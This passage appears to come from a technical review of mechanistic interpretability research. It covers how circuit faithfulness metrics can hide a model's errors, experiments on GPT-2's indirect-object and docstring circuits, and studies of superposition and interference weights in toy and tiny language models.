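Suppose a model has a margin of 3.0 on 99 prompts and −0.5 on one, which it answers incorrectly. Its average margin is 2.965. A circuit with a margin of 3.0 on all 100 prompts answers that one correctly, so it fails to reproduce the model's only error. If $\bar{m}_\emptyset$ is zero, the circuit's score is still 1.01.

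Scores above 1 are a warning sign because they mean the circuit does the task better than the model it is supposed to explain. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a circuit of 189 heads had an average margin of 0.89 with one kind of label and 1.26 with another, while the intact model's margins were 0.55 and 1.14. Something outside the circuit was presumably lowering the model's margin.

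The score also depends on how researchers take the average. If a model has margins of 4 and 1 on two prompts and a circuit has 2 and 1.5, dividing the circuit's average margin by the model's gives 70%, but averaging the ratios for each prompt gives 100%. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that averaging the ratios gave substantially higher scores for the published indirect object circuit, and that scores also changed with the type of ablation.

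Average KL divergence can also hide large failures. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso ran three published circuits on a million combinations of a prompt and a source of replacement values. The indirect object circuit had an average divergence of 5.15 and a maximum of 14.64. Many of its worst cases involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace, so the researchers suspected that components outside the circuit become active in such sentences. The replacement values can also cause a large divergence. For a circuit that completes Python documentation, a single prompt supplied the replacement values in seven of the ten worst cases.

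### Agreement on correct answers and on errors

To keep errors from disappearing into an average, Zhang and colleagues divide the prompts by whether the full model answers correctly. If $\hat{y}_M$ is the model's answer, $\hat{y}_C$ the circuit's and $y$ the correct one, they measure

$$A_{\text{ok}} = P(\hat{y}_C = \hat{y}_M \mid \hat{y}_M = y) \qquad A_{\text{err}} = P(\hat{y}_C = \hat{y}_M \mid \hat{y}_M \neq y)$$

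The two measures are correct agreement and error agreement. A circuit reproduces an error only if it gives the same wrong answer as the model. The researchers also suggest recording how often the circuit gives any wrong answer on the prompts the model gets wrong, which separates circuits that correct the model from those that make different mistakes.

If a model errs on 1% of prompts, a circuit that always answers correctly agrees with it 99% of the time but reproduces none of its errors. Another circuit might reproduce half the errors but get wrong 1% of the prompts the model answers correctly. Its overall agreement is about 98.5%, so a researcher comparing only overall agreement would choose the first circuit, even though the second is better at reproducing the model's errors.

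A statistic from research on vision avoids this. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) compared the errors of people and image classifiers using

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of cases in which both are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected from their accuracies alone. For the circuit that is always correct, both shares are 0.99 and $\kappa$ is zero. As *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out, this happens whenever exactly one of the two is perfect, regardless of the other's accuracy. The circuit that reproduces half the errors scores about 0.39 on a task with two possible answers. With more answers, $\kappa$ doesn't show whether the two made the same mistake, so error agreement is the stricter test.

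Average faithfulness doesn't reliably identify the circuit that agrees with the model most often. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits found by the same method on four tasks. On three tasks, they checked how often each circuit gave the model's answer on new prompts, and on the fourth, how often it gave an acceptable answer. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the lower average KL divergence did worse on this check. The losses on the check averaged only one or two percentage points.

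They attribute part of the problem to context distortion, meaning that ablating the rest of the model changes the inputs to the circuit's own components. When they restored some of the intact model's signals in 100 pairs that faithfulness had ranked wrongly, the ranking reversed in 96. Their check provides little evidence about errors on the indirect object task, where the published circuit scored 99% on 100 prompts. At the error rate Zhang and colleagues measured, a sample of that size would contain about one error.

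### Four methods on the indirect object task

Zhang and colleagues needed a much larger sample because GPT-2 small picked the wrong one of the two names in only 884 of 100,000 test prompts. They tested the circuits on all 884 and on 10,000 of the prompts the model answered correctly.

Kevin Wang and colleagues published the manual circuit, which keeps 26 heads at particular token positions and leaves all the feed-forward blocks running. ACDC, described earlier, tests connections one at a time. EAP-IG, from *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), uses gradients to estimate the importance of every connection, and its circuit here keeps about a fifth of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections. Edge Pruning learns a gate for each connection, and its results are averages over three circuits.

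The objective for all three automatic methods was to match the model's full output distribution, including on its errors, with no reward for correct answers. For resample ablation, the researchers took replacement values from similar sentences with three different names, and for mean ablation they averaged such values.

| Circuit | Faithfulness, mean ablation | Correct agreement, mean | Error agreement, mean | Correct agreement, resample | Error agreement, resample |
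|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, 26 heads | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC, 402 connections | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 connections | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 connections | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.7% | 17.6% |

Under mean ablation, the manual circuit chose the correct name on about 85% of the prompts that the model got wrong. It therefore reproduced only about 15% of the model's errors, whereas choosing between the two names at random would have reproduced about half. The researchers also tried optimal ablation, which replaces each component's output with a constant trained to keep the circuit close to the model. Agreement with the model was then at least 99% on prompts the model got right, but still only 8.1% to 44.0% on prompts it got wrong.

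Resample ablation raised error agreement but lowered correct agreement. This could be because the circuits became less reliable in general and reproduced some errors by accident.

A method can closely match the model's output distribution and still miss its errors, partly because changing the answer can add very little KL divergence. Suppose the model gives the wrong name a probability of 55% and the correct name 45%, and a circuit reverses these figures. The divergence is only 0.02. If the model gives the correct name 90% and the circuit gives it 99%, the answer stays the same but the divergence is 0.14, about seven times as large. A method that minimises average divergence may therefore do more to fix the second difference than the first.

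### A docstring circuit that reproduces errors

The gap doesn't appear in every case. Zhang and colleagues also studied a four-layer model without feed-forward blocks on a docstring task. Docstrings are notes in a Python program that explain what a function does. Here the docstring describes the function's arguments in order, and the model has to name the next one from a fixed list of 14 candidates. It got 3,536 of 10,000 prompts wrong.

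| Circuit | Ablation | Faithfulness | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, 8 heads | mean | 1.02 | 77.1% | 35.8% |
| Manual, 8 heads | resample | 0.77 | 47.2% | 38.9% |
| EAP-IG, 500 connections | mean | 0.65 | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| EAP-IG, 500 connections | resample | 0.84 | 66.3% | 66.3% |
| EAP-IG, 500 connections | optimal | 1.04 | 89.9% | 60.0% |

Under mean and resample ablation, the EAP-IG circuit reproduced about two thirds of the model's errors and a similar share of its correct answers. Choosing at random from 14 candidates would match only about 7% of the errors.

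Under mean ablation, a researcher choosing by average faithfulness would have picked the manual circuit, which scored 1.02 compared with 0.65 for the EAP-IG circuit. But the EAP-IG circuit gave the model's answer more often overall, on about 67% of prompts compared with 63%.

The manual circuit shows why the gap between the two kinds of agreement isn't enough on its own. Switching from mean to resample ablation reduced the gap from 41 points to 8, but almost entirely because the circuit gave fewer correct answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both agreement figures, along with the number of errors, the size of the circuit and the type of ablation.

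### Whether errors are too rare to learn from

One possible reason for the gap is that the examples used to find a circuit include too few of the model's errors. For the indirect object task, the model made errors on only 135 of the 13,000 prompts used to find circuits. To test this explanation, Zhang and colleagues used settings from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public collection of tasks, in which three larger models answer multiple-choice science questions and one of them also solves subtraction problems. In these settings, errors made up between 4.9% and 41.1% of the examples used to find circuits.

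In some settings, circuits still matched the model's correct answers more often than its errors, even when many of the search examples were errors. On the harder science questions, Gemma-2 2B got 38.4% of the search examples wrong. A circuit with 1% of the connections matched 80.3% of the model's correct answers and 54.4% of its errors.

The benchmark's two summary scores for the same setting were nearly perfect. The area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size was 1.00, where 1 is a perfect match, and the area between that curve and 1 was 0.05, where 0 is perfect. But about 80% of the weight in these scores comes from circuits that keep at least a fifth of the connections, so the scores are weak evidence about small ones.

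The researchers then ran a follow-up ACDC search on the indirect object task, giving the existing errors half the total weight. This raised error agreement from 9.3% to 37.0% and lowered correct agreement from 98.7% to 91.0%. Searching on 500 distinct errors and 500 correct examples gave 44.2% error agreement and 91.4% correct agreement.

The rarity of errors therefore explains part of the gap. But at the error rate of the full test set, the search reweighted toward errors would match about 245 more errors and about 7,600 fewer correct answers.

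### Whether errors are only close calls

Errors may also be hard to reproduce because the model's top two answers are often nearly tied when it makes them, so a small difference between the circuit and the model can change the answer. To test this, the researchers paired each error with a correct answer that had the same gap between the model's top two logits, to within 0.1. If circuits were just imprecise, they should reproduce the errors and the paired correct answers equally often.

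The table shows correct agreement minus error agreement, in percentage points, before and after this matching.

| Setting | All prompts | Matched prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, manual circuit, mean ablation | 84.3 | 80.1 |
| Indirect object, EAP-IG, mean ablation | 57.4 | 39.5 |
| Indirect object, EAP-IG, resample ablation | 46.4 | 21.6 |
| Docstring, manual circuit, mean ablation | 41.3 | 37.1 |
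| Docstring, EAP-IG, mean ablation | −3.8 | −12.6 |
| Harder science questions, Llama-3.1 8B, 2% of connections | 25.1 | −8.2 |

For Llama-3.1 8B, close calls account for the whole gap. Its circuit reproduced 80.0% of all correct answers but only 46.7% of the close ones, less than the 54.9% of errors it reproduced. On the easier science questions, Gemma-2 2B still had gaps of 15 to 21 points when its circuits included 5% to 20% of the connections. The test was weakest for subtraction, where the researchers found matches for only 20 of 56 errors.

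On the indirect object task, a gap remained for all four methods under all three kinds of ablation, so these circuits are biased towards the correct name. They respond weakly to some of what makes the model err. On the matched prompts, the manual circuit under mean ablation chose the wrong name in 14.8% of the cases where the model did and 5.1% of the cases where the model didn't. The two rates would be the same if the circuit's errors were unrelated to the model's.

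Matching also helps explain the higher error agreement under resample ablation. With this ablation, the manual circuit reproduced 40.0% of the matched errors, but it also chose the wrong name on 28.7% of the close prompts that the model got right. Much of the apparent improvement came from the circuit making more errors on close prompts, whether or not the model got them right.

### Whether a constant bias would do as well

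If the parts outside a circuit always pushed the model towards the wrong name by the same amount, a researcher could reproduce their effect by adding a constant to that name's logit. A fixed preference would then be enough to explain what the circuit leaves out.

In another attempted repair, Zhang and colleagues took replacement values from prompts that the model gets wrong instead of using averages over ordinary prompts. Error agreement rose on the indirect object task. As a control, they shifted the logits towards the repeated name, which reproduced at least as many errors and lost about as many correct answers. The new replacement values may therefore have done little more than bias the circuit towards one name.

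Adding a fitted constant bias to each answer letter's logit made a small circuit agree more often with Qwen-2.5 0.5B on the harder science questions. On 169 held-out questions, error agreement rose from 38.5% to 62.8% and correct agreement from 59.3% to 70.3%. The circuit had evidently distorted the model's preferences among the letters, but correcting its output doesn't show which components produce those preferences in the model.

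### Restoring 63 omitted nodes

To find out what was missing from the manual indirect object circuit, the researchers searched for omitted heads to put back. They treated each head at each type of token position as a separate node, which gave 3,574 candidates. The search repeated these steps:

1. Use gradients to estimate which omitted nodes would most help the circuit match the model.
2. Add the best candidates singly, in pairs and in larger groups, and run each version on all the training prompts.
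3. Keep the version with the highest score, and remove earlier additions that no longer help.

The score was

$$J(C) = A_{\text{err}}(C) - 8\,\max\big(0,\; A_{\text{ok}}(C_0) - A_{\text{ok}}(C) - 0.005\big) - \lambda P(C)$$

where $C_0$ is the original circuit, $P(C)$ is the number of added nodes and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each. The circuit could lose half a percentage point of correct agreement without a penalty, but any further loss counted eight times over. After a final round of removals on separate validation prompts, 63 nodes were left. The researchers then tested the extended circuit on 26,000 new prompts with 225 model errors.

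| Circuit | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.34% | 14.22% |
| Original with a constant bias towards the repeated name | 98.93% | 20.44% |
| Original with the 63 selected nodes | 98.93% | 75.11% |

The extension reproduced 137 more errors but stopped reproducing 106 correct answers. Overall agreement rose only from 98.6% to 98.7%, so a researcher tracking that figure would hardly have noticed the change.

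The constant bias had the same correct agreement as the extension but reproduced few of the model's errors, so the missing contributions must vary with the prompt. Random extensions with a similar structure had error agreements between 17.33% and 41.33%, with a median of 29.33%. Restoring almost any heads brought the circuit somewhat closer to the model, but restoring the selected nodes brought it much closer.

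The gain was smaller under resample ablation, where error agreement rose from 40.89% to 60.89%. Correct agreement also rose, from 91.41% to 97.67%, so the extension did not improve error agreement by reducing correct agreement. In a further check on 5,200 new prompts, however, correct agreement fell by 0.85 points, more than the researchers had meant to allow.

The repair also enlarged the circuit from 26 nodes to 89 and still left a quarter of the errors unexplained.

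### Two routes to the wrong name

Zhang and colleagues next traced how the restored nodes produced the 137 recovered errors. In one example, the prompt is "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". The original circuit correctly answers "Sara", but the model and the extended circuit answer "Courtney".

The original circuit already contains S-inhibition heads, which read information at the second "Courtney" and change the name movers' queries to keep the name movers from copying the repeated name. Some of the restored heads retrieve information from the object word, "bone". This changes what the S-inhibition heads pass on, so the name movers attend more to "Courtney" and copy it.

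To test this route, the researchers took the changed part of the S-inhibition signal from the extended circuit and inserted it into the name movers' queries in the original circuit, without changing the keys or values. The original circuit then chose the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts.

To test the role of the object word, they replaced the information that the restored heads in the extended circuit retrieved from that word with what those heads would have retrieved from "snack". This corrected the circuit's answer on 107 prompts. When they repeated the replacement but held the S-inhibition heads at their earlier outputs, 68 of those corrections disappeared and 39 remained, so object words must also affect the answer by routes that don't pass through the S-inhibition heads. The experiment doesn't show which property of a word matters, but it fits uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's finding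 that the circuit did worst with certain objects.

In the other example, the model chooses "Vanessa" instead of "Katie". Here the omitted heads change how later heads find the correct name. Five restored heads in the first layer write to the position of "Katie", and feed-forward blocks transform the result, which changes the keys that the name movers use. One name mover then retrieves less from "Katie" and a negative name mover, a suppressor like L10H7, retrieves more, and both changes favour "Vanessa".

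Inserting the changed keys at the correct name's position reproduced 35 of the 137 errors, while inserting them at other positions reproduced none. Since 120 and 35 add up to 18 more than 137, at least 18 errors must be reproducible by either route alone.

In both examples, the omitted heads change what the circuit's own heads compute, so adding up the direct contributions from the original circuit would miss this effect.

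The counts don't measure how large each effect is. Suppose the original circuit has a margin of 0.2 and the extended one −0.6. A route that lowers the margin by 0.3 is enough to reproduce the error but accounts for less than half the difference. Measuring the change in margin along each route would show how much the others contribute.

### Why reproducing errors is necessary but not sufficient

A circuit that answers correctly where the model errs can't fully explain the model's behaviour, though it could still explain how the model succeeds. For example, the circuits that Rai and colleagues used for comparison came only from prompts that a model completed correctly, so there was no reason to expect them to contain the causes of its errors.

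A circuit can reproduce an error yet leave out the components that cause it. In the four-head example, suppose each faulty head subtracts 0.8 on every prompt. If a researcher keeps only the sound head and uses mean ablation, the averages that replace the three faulty heads' outputs still subtract 2.4 in total. The circuit then has a margin of −0.4 and reproduces the error without any of the faulty heads. Zero ablation would reveal the omission, because it would remove the 2.4 subtraction and the circuit would no longer make the error.

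High error agreement is also weak evidence when a model always makes the same mistake. GPT-2 XL gets every prompt with three closing parentheses wrong. If it always chose `))`, a single head that promoted `))` regardless of the prompt would reproduce every error. GPT-2 Small would be a better test because it gets 49% of these prompts right. Its margins are probably small, so a researcher would also need to compare its errors with correct answers that have equally small margins.

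Different mechanisms can also lead to the same wrong answer. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) suggests that some errors occur because the correct components are too weakly active to overcome another circuit. Asked who made the Bluesmobile, a model might name the film *The Blues Brothers* instead of Dodge because a general tendency to associate related words outweighs the correct components. The errors that Zhang and colleagues traced involve changed computation instead.

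A match on a single prompt is also weak evidence about the underlying algorithm. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that a circuit's output on one input can move further from the model's as the circuit becomes more complete. Agreement across many errors is better evidence, but several different circuits may achieve it.

*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) explains that faithfulness measures how much performance a circuit can support, while ablating the circuit tests how much the intact model depends on it. Ablation can test errors in the same way. The counts for the two routes come from running the original and extended circuits with the rest of the model's heads ablated. A researcher could instead ablate the 63 nodes in the otherwise intact model. If those nodes cause the model's errors, many of the wrong answers should become correct, and ablating randomly chosen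 similar nodes should correct far fewer.

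## Finding harmful connections in the weights

Zhang and colleagues traced errors to groups of attention heads, but a single head connects to many later components and to every token in the vocabulary. It may help through some of those connections and do harm through others. Researchers at Anthropic have looked for individual harmful connections in very small models. They expected to find them because of superposition, in which a model represents more features than its internal vectors have dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "the text is in French", that corresponds to a direction in those vectors.

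### Three features in two dimensions

A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. If a model uses more directions than that, some must overlap, and reading one feature also picks up part of another. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks that stored more features than they had dimensions when most features were usually absent.

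*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features in two dimensions. Each feature has a direction of length 1, at 120° to the other two, so the dot product of any two directions is −1/2. The network multiplies each direction by its feature's value and adds the results. To read a feature back, it takes the dot product of this sum with the feature's direction and replaces any negative result with zero. The table shows the results for several sets of values.

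| Feature values | Dot products | Final readings |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The model recovers a feature perfectly when it occurs alone. When two occur together, both readings shrink and the weaker one can vanish. Three features of equal strength cancel completely, so no readout could distinguish them from an empty input. The arrangement works only if the features rarely occur together.

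Researchers call the stray part of a reading interference. Here the word refers to overlapping directions, not to whole mechanisms that outweigh or change one another. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) notes that positive dot products are more harmful than negative ones because they can make an absent feature look present. But *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) found that overlap can reinforce the correct reading when features are strongly correlated.

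### Virtual weights and interference weights

Overlapping directions also create unwanted connections. Let $v$ be the vector that one unit writes into the residual stream, and $u$ the vector along which a later unit reads it. The strength of the direct connection between them is

$$w = v \cdot u$$

This is a virtual weight. The model doesn't store it, but anyone can compute it from the stored weights. Rai and colleagues were ranking virtual weights when they ranked tokens by their dot products with a neuron's fixed vector.

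In the example with three features, six of the nine virtual weights connect a feature to another feature's reading. In a perfect network these six would be zero, but here each is −1/2. The network can't correct one without disturbing others, because all nine depend on the same three vectors. Such weights are called interference weights, meaning virtual weights that either don't improve the model's predictions or make them worse.

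### A toy model with a known answer

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied networks in which they knew the right connections in advance. They published it in July as an informal note and asked readers to place low confidence in all its claims.

Their first network was trained to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Each feature was present only 2% of the time. The network only had to connect each feature to itself, so only 100 of its 10,000 virtual weights were useful. The researchers trained it twice from different random starting points. The useful weights were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. With longer training, the useful weights matched perfectly between runs, but the interference weights still didn't match.

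In that network the useful weights were also the largest, so a researcher could simply have ignored the small ones. Earlier work on a language model had suggested that the two kinds overlap in size. Olah and colleagues therefore built a second network to imitate the rule

$$y = \text{ReLU}(Ax - 0.1)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrix $A$ connects 128 inputs to 128 outputs in eight separate blocks, and about 10% of the possible connections within each block exist. That makes roughly 205 real connections out of 16,384. The network had to squeeze all of them through 16 dimensions, and this time real and interference weights overlapped in size.

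The note compares two main definitions of interference:

- Distance from an ideal: interference is the difference between a virtual weight and the value it would have if training could set every connection freely.
- Effect on loss: a virtual weight is interference if ablating it doesn't raise the loss.

Suppose the ideal value of a connection is 1.0 and the network's virtual weight is 0.6. Under the first definition, the weight contains −0.4 of interference. Under the second, it isn't an interference weight, because the network works better with it. Both definitions take a lot of computation to apply, since a model with a million features has a trillion possible connections. The researchers therefore tried substitutes that need less computation, such as a weight's size, its average contribution, and how often the units at both ends are active together.

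In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) reproduced the second network but kept the compressing weights fixed during training. They object that ablating one weight at a time misses interactions between weights, the same problem that arises with heads. Their method learns which weights to keep as a set, and its best sets gave a lower loss than the intact network. Removing interference weights together therefore improved the output in this toy model.

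Olah and colleagues also doubt that the weights of several circuits just add up when a network stores them in the same space. Suppose two circuits each double one feature, and the network stores both features in one dimension with opposite signs, $h = f_1 - f_2$. A single weight of 2 serves both circuits, whereas their separate weights would add up to 4. Each circuit works when its feature occurs alone, but if both features have the value 1, $h$ is zero and neither circuit outputs anything. The features cancel before they are doubled, so neither circuit outweighs the other at the output.

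### From 2.9 million parameters to 331 million virtual weights

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a transformer trained on real text, about 98 million tokens of English and code. The model has one layer with four attention heads and 1,024 feed-forward neurons, a 256-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It has no normalisation, so each virtual weight is an exact product of weight matrices.

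A single neuron often responds to several unrelated features. To get units that are easier to interpret, the researchers trained a transcoder, a wider layer that approximates the feed-forward block using 4,096 features, only a few of which are active at a time. They add the approximation error back at the end, so the expanded model gives the same output as the original.

They then computed a virtual weight for every possible connection between these units. The input has 5,120 units, one for each vocabulary token and one for each of 1,024 positions.

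| Connection | Number of weights | Millions, rounded |
|---|---|---|
| Input directly to logits | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 |
| Input directly to features | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 |
| Features to logits | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 |
| Input through a head to logits | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 |
| Input through a head to features | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 |
| Pairs of inputs that set a head's attention | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104.9 |
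| All | | 331.4 |

The original model has 2.9 million parameters, so the expansion multiplies the number of weights by more than 100. The new weights can't vary independently, because they all come from the same small matrices. Ablating one of them in the expanded model doesn't correspond to any edit of the original.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues score each virtual weight in two ways. Effectiveness measures how much the weight influences the output distribution. If $a$ lists the changes that the weight makes to the logits, and $p$ holds the model's token probabilities, then

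$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}_p(a)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the text. This is half the average of $V$, the measure that Gong and colleagues used to compare heads, and it approximates the KL divergence that removing the weight would cause. For a weight that runs from a unit with activation $s$ to the logit of token $j$, it becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2 p_j(1-p_j)\big]$$

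Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is ablated. For the same kind of weight, with $t$ as the correct token,

$$\text{helpfulness}(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1 - p_j(1-e^{-sw})\big) + sw\,\mathbf{1}_{j=t}\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}_{j=t}$ is 1 if token $j$ is correct and 0 otherwise. A negative value means that the model does better without the weight. Both scores are in nats, the unit of loss under natural logarithms.

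Under the first formula, a large weight can have almost no effect if other contributions always make its target token very unlikely when the source is active. With $s = 1$, a weight of 3 to a token with a probability of 0.0001 has an effectiveness of 0.00045, while a weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.3 has an effectiveness of 0.105, more than 200 times as much.

The second formula shows that "harmful" describes an average. When the token with a probability of 0.3 is correct, ablating its weight of 1 raises the loss by 0.79, and when it is wrong, the ablation lowers the loss by 0.21. At that probability, the weight helps overall if its token is correct more than 21% of the time. Turner and colleagues needed a lot of text to establish the sign of the average, because most of the weights they examined in detail helped on some tokens and hurt on others. They measured effectiveness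 for every weight. Measuring helpfulness for every connection that ends inside the model would take too much compute, so they mostly relied on samples.

### How the model completes ACETYLCHOLINE

The tiny model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after the token "IN". Three paths contribute to the logits: a direct one from the current token and its position, one through attention, and one through the feed-forward block. Turner and colleagues applied the logit lens to each. The direct path gave its highest score to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely", and the feed-forward path to "ATION". None ranked "E" first, but it was the only continuation that all three scored fairly highly.

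The following logits are invented, but show how this can work.

| Path | E | Mrs | ely | ATION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| Attention | 2.0 | −1.5 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Feed-forward | 2.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 3.5 |
| Sum | 6.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

If we scored each path by whether it ranks the correct token first, as Rai and colleagues scored heads against rival closing tokens, all three would fail. Yet the margin would fall from 2.5 to 1.0 without the direct path, to 0.5 without attention, and to 2.0 without the feed-forward path. All three help because their support for "E" adds up, while their errors fall on different tokens.

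We therefore can't tell whether a part is sound or faulty from its accuracy alone. Among the bracket heads, an inaccurate part could already be helpful. The ACETYLCHOLINE example suggests that this happens in trained models, but one word isn't enough to estimate how often.

The same word, "IN", also has a clear interference weight. Its largest direct virtual weight leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Any effect this weight has moves probability to a wrong token, so its helpfulness must be negative. But other contributions outweigh it, so it causes no error, and its effectiveness is about a thousandth of that of the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues ranked the weights by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" dropped far down the list. "T" came first, "E" came second, and the other leading tokens were plausible upper-case continuations.

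### Harmful weights at every size

Virtual weights of every magnitude included both helpful and harmful ones. The largest weights were useful for some features but misleading for others. A feature that responds to Chinese text had its largest weights to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. For a feature that responds to word endings in French and other European languages, the largest weights connected it to tokens in Arabic script and were both ineffective and harmful.

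Rai and colleagues chose which neurons to score by how each neuron's fixed vector ranked the closing tokens, which amounts to selecting by the rank of a virtual weight. They could have missed a neuron with a smaller but more effective connection to `)))`.

A weight's effectiveness is a better guide than its size to whether it is helpful or harmful. Among 1,111 weights sampled across the whole range of effectiveness, the least effective had helpfulness near zero, the moderately effective were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. Within each family of connections, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

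Turner and colleagues also drew a random sample of 7,765 weights. Of these, 47.6% helped on average, 12.7% had no effect, and about 40% were harmful on average, though for many weights the average was too small to distinguish from zero. The individual scores add up to about 13 times as much help as harm.

The researchers then pruned the expanded model, removing the least effective weights first and measuring the loss on new text.

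| Weights removed | Weights left | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 |

For comparison, the whole model does 4.94 nats better than guessing uniformly among the tokens. Most virtual weights therefore hardly matter, but there are still about 17 times as many in the remaining 15% as there are original parameters. Keeping only 1% seriously damaged the model. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better way to score individual weights would not help much, and that a sparse description would need different units, such as groups of tokens from one language or part of speech.

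The pruning experiment doesn't measure how much damage the harmful weights do together. It removes weights with little effect in either direction and keeps any harmful ones whose effect is large enough to matter. A direct test would remove the harmful weights all at once, as Arora and colleagues' method could in the toy model, and check whether the loss falls.

Scoring weights one at a time can't show which connections are harmful, because the effects of weights may not add up. For example, one feature in the tiny model is active at line breaks in code. Positions reach it both directly and through attention, and the two inputs almost cancel, so ablating either route alone would probably disturb the feature much more than ablating both. The direct weights alone suggest that the feature depends on how far into the text a token is, because the largest positive ones come from positions.

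In the same feature, one input changes the effect of another. Line breaks and ordinary spaces receive similar input through attention, but the direct weights from spaces are strongly negative. The feature therefore needs more input from attention to activate at a space, and it responds strongly only at line breaks. Without the input from attention, the feature would be inactive anyway, so removing the negative weights might change nothing.

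### Whether interference weights form faulty mechanisms

An interference weight is a single connection, while a faulty mechanism is a computation that may involve many connections across several components. Superposition is one way that interference weights could produce a faulty mechanism. The vector that a head writes to raise `)))` also has a virtual weight to every other token, and any positive overlap with `))))` raises that token too. This would look like the noisy promotion that Rai and colleagues observed. Strengthening the head would multiply its useful and harmful connections by the same factor. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) describes a similar problem with features, where modifying one also changes the influence of others that point in nearly the same direction.

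However, the overlap between closing tokens may be useful rather than an accident of limited space. Runs of closing parentheses are likely in similar contexts, so a model may benefit from raising their probabilities together while other components determine which one is predicted. In that case, the connections would help on ordinary code even if they caused errors on some prompts.

The tiny model's most effective weights were all helpful, which is a further reason for caution. If larger models are similar, a head that strongly promotes the wrong token probably does so through connections that are useful on most text. L27H24, the CodeLlama-7b head that always promotes `))`, might be an example. However, many weak interference weights could add up to a large wrong contribution, and a weight that does little harm on average could do a lot on rare inputs.

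Rare inputs might cause harmful interference. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) explains that interference stays small on natural inputs because few features are active at once, but an attacker can design inputs that activate combinations never found in natural data. A line of code with ten open parentheses might also activate features that seldom occur together, even though it isn't an attack.

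A model can also fail on rare inputs without any harmful connections. According to *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026), small models have trouble with rare tasks because training updates from frequent tasks undo what they learned from the rare ones. GPT-2 Small might fail on four closing parentheses because its sound mechanism never fully formed.

Neither of the Anthropic studies examined brackets or traced a model's errors to a mechanism made of interference weights. A researcher could look for such a mechanism by taking the heads that push a model towards the wrong closing token and measuring how helpful their connections to the closing tokens are on ordinary code. The researcher could then ablate the harmful connections together on bracket prompts and compare the change in margin with the sum of the changes from ablating each one alone. If the connections were helpful on ordinary code,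 interference weights would be an unlikely explanation for the errors, however often the heads were wrong about brackets.

A separate check would be to train the same model from several random starting points. In the toy model, useful weights recurred across runs, but interference weights did not. If all the runs made the same bracket errors through similar connections, accidental overlap would probably not be the cause.
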